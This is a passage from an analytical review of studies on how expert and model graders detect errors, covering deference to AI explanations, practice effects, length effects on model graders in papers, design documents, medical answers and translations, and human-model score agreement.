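### Better judgment, deference or repetition

The experts may also have improved because they deferred to a good model, or because they looked at the same claims several times.

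There is good reason to suspect deference. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had lay raters check single AI-written sentences, and focused on 280 on which a model checker was unsure. When the checker was right, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to 86%. When it was wrong, the same help made them significantly less accurate than raters without it. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped less when the checker was right (79%) but did not lower accuracy when it was wrong.

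*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that model explanations made people worse at spotting incorrect answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed lay raters a model's two most likely answers to hard questions. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance.

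The experts in *DeepFact* saw the model's verdict and explanation, the kind of help that led to deference elsewhere. To show that they did not simply defer, Huang and colleagues broke down the results by whether the expert and the model had each been right. The published percentages match the first round of disputes and convert to these counts:

| Expert unaided | Model | Items | Expert right afterward |
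|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted 80% of the correct challenges and 17% of the incorrect ones. If they had accepted every challenge, their accuracy would have equaled the model's 72.7%. They reached 80.4%, so deference alone can't explain the first and largest gain.

However, a general tendency toward suspicion might explain this result. Most of the items were false, so an expert who settled every dispute by choosing "not supported" would have done well. If true items were as common among the 63 disputes as in the whole set, that expert would have settled about 53 correctly, compared with the 51 that the experts actually settled correctly.

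The labels on the other claims show that the experts did not always follow this rule. At most 260 of the 621 claims were undisputed in the first round, but about 366 were finally labeled as supported, so at least about 106 of those must have been disputed. The experts could still have leaned toward "not supported", and accuracy by label would show how much this contributed.

The later rounds are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't break them down the same way. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 scored 87.2% on the whole test set, close to the experts' final 90.9% on the known-answer items, so experts who accepted nearly everything it proposed might have done about as well. But the two scores cover different claims, and the 87.2% is partly circular because the experts had already revised the labels in response to the model's own challenges.

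The study does less to rule out repetition as the cause of the improvement. The experts saw the same claims again in each round, and no group rechecked its labels without a model's challenge. The researchers point out that accuracy rose as the challengers got stronger, but the strongest challenger also came last, when the experts had had the most practice. Using the challengers in a different order for each expert would have separated the effect of challenger strength from the effect of practice.

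Practice can improve accuracy on this kind of task. The lay raters in the study by Jain and colleagues improved from 75.1% to 82.7% without help between the first and last waves. That 7.6-point gain is much smaller than the 19.6 points the specialists gained in one round, but the specialists spent far longer on each claim, and a second look at a hard claim may help more than practice on other claims.

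The best evidence against repetition as the explanation comes from a version in which models replaced the experts. Each model checked the claims once, then judged disputes between its own verdicts and another model's. The resulting labels were more accurate than the other model's in every pairing, even when a weaker model judged a stronger one. Models don't get better with practice in this setup, so comparing two cases seems to help by itself.

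This still doesn't establish that people judge disputes better than they label claims. A dispute gives the expert the results of a second search, which finds things the first one missed. A colleague's notes, or another 17 minutes per claim, might also have helped the experts. Lay raters who saw one model-written case on each side did no better than unaided raters, so the contrast between opposing arguments was not enough to help them.

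Most likely, new evidence from the model produced much of the gain, and the experts added to it by filtering out most of the model's mistakes, at least in the first round.

### What agreement would have missed

Huang and colleagues argue that researchers rely too heavily on agreement to show that expert labels are good, because it misses blind spots that experts share and can hide unresolved disputes. Their pilot also gave them reason to distrust second opinions, because a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first or settled on the same superficial judgment. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. In research reports, the same effect could hide a fall in accuracy, but the paper gives no figures for it, and the main study had no second expert who could have confirmed it.

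The breakdown of disputes shows that the experts were wrong on 56 items and SmolAgents on 39. Both were wrong on 16 items, close to the roughly 15 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. SmolAgents was therefore a useful second checker even though it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two specialists trained on the same literature might share many more mistakes.

### The missing comparison for length

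*DeepFact* shows that specialists can miss many errors in research reports, but not that length is the cause, because no group checked the same claims outside a long report. The claims were also technical, often combined several sources, and could require long searches, so an expert might have found them just as hard to check in a one-paragraph answer.

The specialists' 60.8% is not directly comparable with the 75.1% that unaided lay raters achieved on single sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues, because those sentences came from a realistic sample of chatbot responses, while most of the specialists' test items were deliberate falsehoods. With the detection rate estimated above, the specialists would score about 81% on the unfalsified claims, so the mix of items alone could account for the difference.

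In the pilot, which provides the most direct observation about length, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but performed worse as the report and the checking session went on. The researchers give no measurements of this decline. To reduce the problem in the main study, they gave experts fewer claims to check and software that let them stop and resume later. The overall accuracy figure doesn't separate out any errors that fatigue still caused.

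A follow-up study could show some experts each claim with only its paragraph and citations, and show others the full report. If both groups had the same time and did equally well, the length of the surrounding report would not be the problem. Assigning the claims in random order would separate the effect of fatigue from that of position in the report, since experts who work from beginning to end are most tired at the end. The existing data could provide a first indication, because the researchers know where each planted error was, but with eight errors per report, only a large effect would stand out.

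## Model graders given the same errors in shorter and longer texts

Testing whether people miss more errors in longer texts is expensive, because checking takes hours and each rater can be tested on a given error only once. A model grader has no memory of earlier sessions, so researchers can show it the same error in a short text and a long one as often as they like. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) spent about $5,000 to have ten models read 83 scientific papers eight times each and to run several further experiments. The experts who ranked reports for ScholarQA-CS2 together earned more than that for 400 rankings.

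### A whole paper or a single page

The SPOT benchmark consists of 83 papers containing 91 errors that their authors acknowledged, such as a reused image or a number that differs between the text and a table. The average paper has about 12,900 tokens (roughly 9,700 words) and 17.5 images. Models had to list every error they found and its location. A listed error counted as correct if its location matched a known error and another model confirmed that both descriptions referred to the same problem.

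To test the effect of length, the researchers gave five models only the page with the error in each of 36 cases. The table shows how many percentage points precision (the share of listed errors that were correct) and the detection rate changed compared with when the models were given the whole paper.

| Model | Detection rate in whole papers, all 91 errors | Change in precision | Change in detection rate |
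|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | +4.7 | +13.5 |
| o3 | 21.1% | +3.7 | +8.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 6.0% | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.4% | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Four of the five models did better with the single page than with the whole paper. Across the 36 cases, Gemini found about five more errors and o3 three more, while Claude and Llama each gained less than one. The gains for Gemini and o3 are substantial given their low starting points. The published results imply that in whole papers, these two models found only about 6% of the errors that require looking at a figure, and most of the 36 cases involved such errors.

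Qwen2.5-VL-72B's results did not change with length. Son and colleagues conclude that its problem was a lack of ability rather than the length of the text. But a model that finds almost nothing in a whole paper has little room to do worse as texts get longer, so this test could hardly have shown an effect. In another experiment, the researchers removed all the figures from papers whose errors didn't depend on them, and Qwen's detection rate rose from 0% to 4.7%, so the amount of surrounding material did seem to affect its performance there.

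Giving a model only the relevant page also tells it where to look. The published rates imply that o3 listed nearly four problems per paper. If it always lists about four, it will spread them over the whole paper when it has the whole paper, and put all four on the right page when it has only that page. Its detection rate could then rise even if it read every sentence equally well in both conditions. A third condition, with the whole paper and an instruction to check one particular page, would separate the difficulty of searching from any distraction caused by the other pages.

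The choice of cases also favored the single page, because the researchers left out errors that spanned several sections and mathematical errors, which often depend on definitions elsewhere in the paper. In one chemistry paper, o3 wrongly reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, one for the acid before mixing and the other for the final mixture. A shorter extract would not have prevented that mistake if it left out the explanation of the two concentrations.

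### A sharp drop in design documents

SPOT compares only two lengths, so it can't distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues tested seven length ranges in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of Japanese software design documents and planted two inconsistencies in one document of each pair, for example by changing a process name from "execute" to "execution". The models converted the documents to Markdown, a simple text format, and then looked for inconsistencies. Each detection rate below comes from five pairs of documents, with ten runs per pair.

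| Length in Japanese characters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| 500–1,500 | 82% | 93% | 92% |
| 1,500–2,500 | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| 2,500–4,000 | 70% | 88% | 91% |
| 4,000–5,000 | 56% | 83% | 89% |
| 5,000–6,000 | 13% | 48% | 47% |
| 6,000–7,000 | 8% | 14% | 33% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 7 points between the shortest documents and those of 4,000 to 5,000 characters, then by another 42 points in the next length range. (5,000 Japanese characters are very roughly equivalent to 2,000 to 2,500 English words.) No other study covered so far reports such a clear threshold.

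The threshold may have little to do with the models' judgment, though. Fukuda and colleagues traced the drop partly to information lost in the conversion to Markdown and partly to inconsistencies the models missed even when all the information had survived, but they don't report how much each contributed. All three models could write at most 4,096 tokens per reply, and a Markdown copy of a 5,000-character document could come close to that limit. This might explain why models of different ability failed at the same length.

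With only five pairs in each range, an average detection rate of 47% could also mean that GPT-4o found nearly everything in some documents and nearly nothing in others. The researchers used different documents at each length instead of extending the same ones, so content varied along with length.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. There is no reason to expect current models to fail at 5,000 characters.

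### Errors inserted into medical answers

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, studied texts closer in length to ordinary chat answers. They had a model insert one error into each answer to a medical question. One altered answer recommended aspirin for a child with an ear infection, which can be dangerous. GPT-4.1 then scored the original and altered answers separately against the same rubric, a list of criteria physicians had written for that question. An error counted as caught if the original got the higher score.

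The answers came from three models that tend to write at different lengths.

| Source of answers | Median tokens | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 204 | 46.7% | 39.3% | 14.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 266 | 38.8% | 46.6% | 14.6% |
| o3 | 492 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% |

The grader caught errors less often in longer answers. The Spearman correlation between the logarithm of length and catching the error was −0.164, which is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. Farrow and colleagues then added length to a regression to see how much it explained the differences between the three sources, and those differences shrank by roughly 35% to 43%.

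The researchers did not vary length themselves, so the sources also differed in other ways. o3's original answers averaged 0.61 on the benchmark's rubrics, while OpenBioLLM's averaged 0.19. A longer, better answer may also state the same point more than once, so it can still satisfy the criterion after an inserted error changes one of those statements.

Random variation in the grader's verdicts also complicates the comparison. When an altered answer scores higher than the original, the grader has missed the error, and some of the apparent detections must also be due to chance. Subtracting the last column from the third gives net detection rates of 32.7% for OpenBioLLM, 24.2% for Kimi K3 and 21.5% for o3. This narrows the gap between Kimi K3 and o3 from 8 points to less than 3, although o3's answers were nearly twice as long.

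Length was probably not the main reason the grader missed errors. A grader using a rubric can only penalize an error that affects one of the rubric's criteria, and few criteria mention a specific dose. In the study's main test on o3's answers, the grader scored the original answer higher in only 20% of pairs with a dosage error, and the altered answer higher in 12%.

All the detectors in this study were models. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs, but they saw the altered passage highlighted and judged only whether the alteration could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They thought it could in 80% of their reviews. Farrow and colleagues therefore did not test whether clinicians would overlook more errors in longer answers.

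### Lower scores for longer translations

Longer texts can lead graders to flag errors that aren't there as well as miss real ones. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four automatic graders that score a translation by comparing it with the original text. MetricX-24 and CometKiwi were metrics trained on human ratings, and the other two were ways of prompting Google's Gemini 2.5.

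The researchers started with a segment of one or two sentences that professional translators had corrected, then added the next segments of the same document until the text had five segments. They considered all of this text error-free, so the scores should have stayed the same. But scores from all four graders fell in all ten languages, by 1.5 to 8.5 points out of 100.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a systematic bias against length, but a constant rate of false alarms could produce the same result. The scoring system deducts 4 points for each minor error and 20 for each major one, and going from one segment to five adds four segments. If a grader wrongly marks an average of f minor errors per segment, then

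fall in score = 4 × 4 × f = 16f

One version of Gemini lowered its scores for longer texts by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the language. To produce that drop, f must be between about 0.11 and 0.53, or one imaginary minor error in every two to nine segments. A grader that adds errors at this rate could judge each segment equally well at every length and still give longer texts lower scores.

The trained metrics probably also learned to associate length with errors, because long translations without errors were rare in their training data. When the researchers trained a version of MetricX to predict errors per unit of length, its scores fell less on passages of more than three segments.

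In one experiment, the researchers inserted the same error into the first segment of a text and lengthened the text by adding correct segments after it. When the error was major, MetricX's scores changed less as the text grew, while Gemini's showed no consistent pattern. The researchers take the MetricX result to mean that a major error gives the metric a strong signal. But they report only total scores, and the smaller changes could also mean that MetricX gave less weight to the original error as it added penalties for imaginary ones. Gemini also marked individual errors, so its output could show whether it kept finding the inserted one.

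The trained metrics also slightly favored the shorter of two translations that bilingual raters considered equally good. Averaged over languages, the shorter one scored higher in 50.4% to 60.4% of pairs, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. Human raters of summaries and answers usually favor longer ones. The difference may come from the task, since a grader who counts errors has more to count in a longer text, while one who gives an overall impression may reward the extra content.

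### Agreement between people and models

Researchers might use models in place of human raters if the models matched human judgments at every length. *DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model scores for 360 answers to questions about software code. Three experts and three recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the answers on correctness, completeness and three other qualities, and the researchers averaged the scores within each panel.

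| Answer length | Share of answers | Correlation between panels | Models' average score minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 53.9% | 0.983 | −4.85 |
| 100–300 words | 14.6% | 0.985 | −1.16 |
| Over 300 words | 31.4% | 0.919 | −3.06 |

The two panels' scores are very highly correlated at every length. But the seemingly small drop in correlation for long answers means that the share of variance in one panel's scores that the other panel's scores don't predict rises from about 3% to 16%.

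The correlation may have fallen because long answers differed less in quality than short ones. Assuming the random errors of both panels stayed the same size, the correlation would fall this much if the standard deviation of quality among long answers were 44% of that among short ones. This is plausible because many of the short answers came from a model that could not see the code and often scored badly.

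Even a correlation of 0.983 does not show that either panel was right. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so the models could score short answers nearly five points lower than people did and still correlate almost perfectly with them. If both panels overlooked an equally serious false statement in every long answer, the correlation would not change. The rubric also rewards answers that match a reference answer, so if the experts used the same rubric, a mistake in the reference would have misled both panels in the same way.

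The raters also split in a way the averages don't show. One expert's scores correlated at only 0.67 to 0.68 with those of the other two, whose scores correlated at 0.92 with each other. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the first expert's idiosyncratic style. However, GPT-5.4's scores correlated more strongly with that expert's (0.87) than with the other two experts' (0.79), while Claude's correlated much more strongly with the other two experts' (0.92) than with the first's (0.66). The raters seem to have judged these answers in two ways, each shared by at least one expert and one model, and agreement can't show which was more accurate.

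Researchers could settle this by planting false statements about checkable facts in short and long answers, then comparing how often each panel detects them. Anyone can look up many of the facts in the code or its documentation. For example, one question is about what a data-scaling tool does to target variables, and according to the documentation, it ignores them.

### What may hold for newer models and for people

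The tests of how length affects error detection all used graders released by mid-2025, and newer models may well do better on long texts. Farrow and colleagues had two newer models regrade o3's answers, and the models caught 40% and 41% of the errors, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. One of them, GLM 5.2, also preferred the altered answer more often. In Litvak's 2026 test of AI peer review, the best system found 71 of 100 planted errors in whole psychology papers, compared with 21% for o3 in SPOT. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so some of that difference may not be progress. Still, the size of the length effects in these older models is weak evidence of their size in current ones.

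People probably find longer texts harder to search too. Finding the one wrong number in a 20-page paper is harder than finding it when given only the relevant page. False alarms also add up when a person's marked errors are summed into a total score. A reader who objects to one correct phrase per page will give a 20-page report a much worse total than a two-page one, even though the reader is just as accurate per page.

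Other causes have no close human equivalent. A model can lose part of a document when it reaches a limit on the length of its reply, and a metric's training data can contain too few long error-free examples. The threshold in the design documents is therefore poor evidence that people's accuracy would collapse at a similar length.

Unlike models, people may get tired or stop reading because their pay is fixed, so human accuracy may fall on long texts even if a model's holds up. But an experienced reader may know which parts of a paper deserve the most attention.

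Models would be useful for preparing experiments on people. Researchers could test several models on hundreds of planted errors in texts of many lengths, then show people a small selection, including some errors that the models found equally well at every length and some that they missed only in long texts.

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute describe a statistical method that could help with the analysis. It puts the scores of people and models into one regression, with the type of grader and the length of the response among the predictors. Adding an interaction between those two would give

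score = β₀ + β₁·grader + β₂·length + β₃·(grader × length)

Here β₃ measures how much the effect of length on scores differs between people and models. Unlike a single agreement figure, the method separates systematic differences from noise, but the researchers demonstrate it only on simulated data. A β₃ near zero would mean that length affects both groups' scores about equally. To find out whether length affects their accuracy, researchers would have to model whether each grader caught a known error instead of the score each gave.
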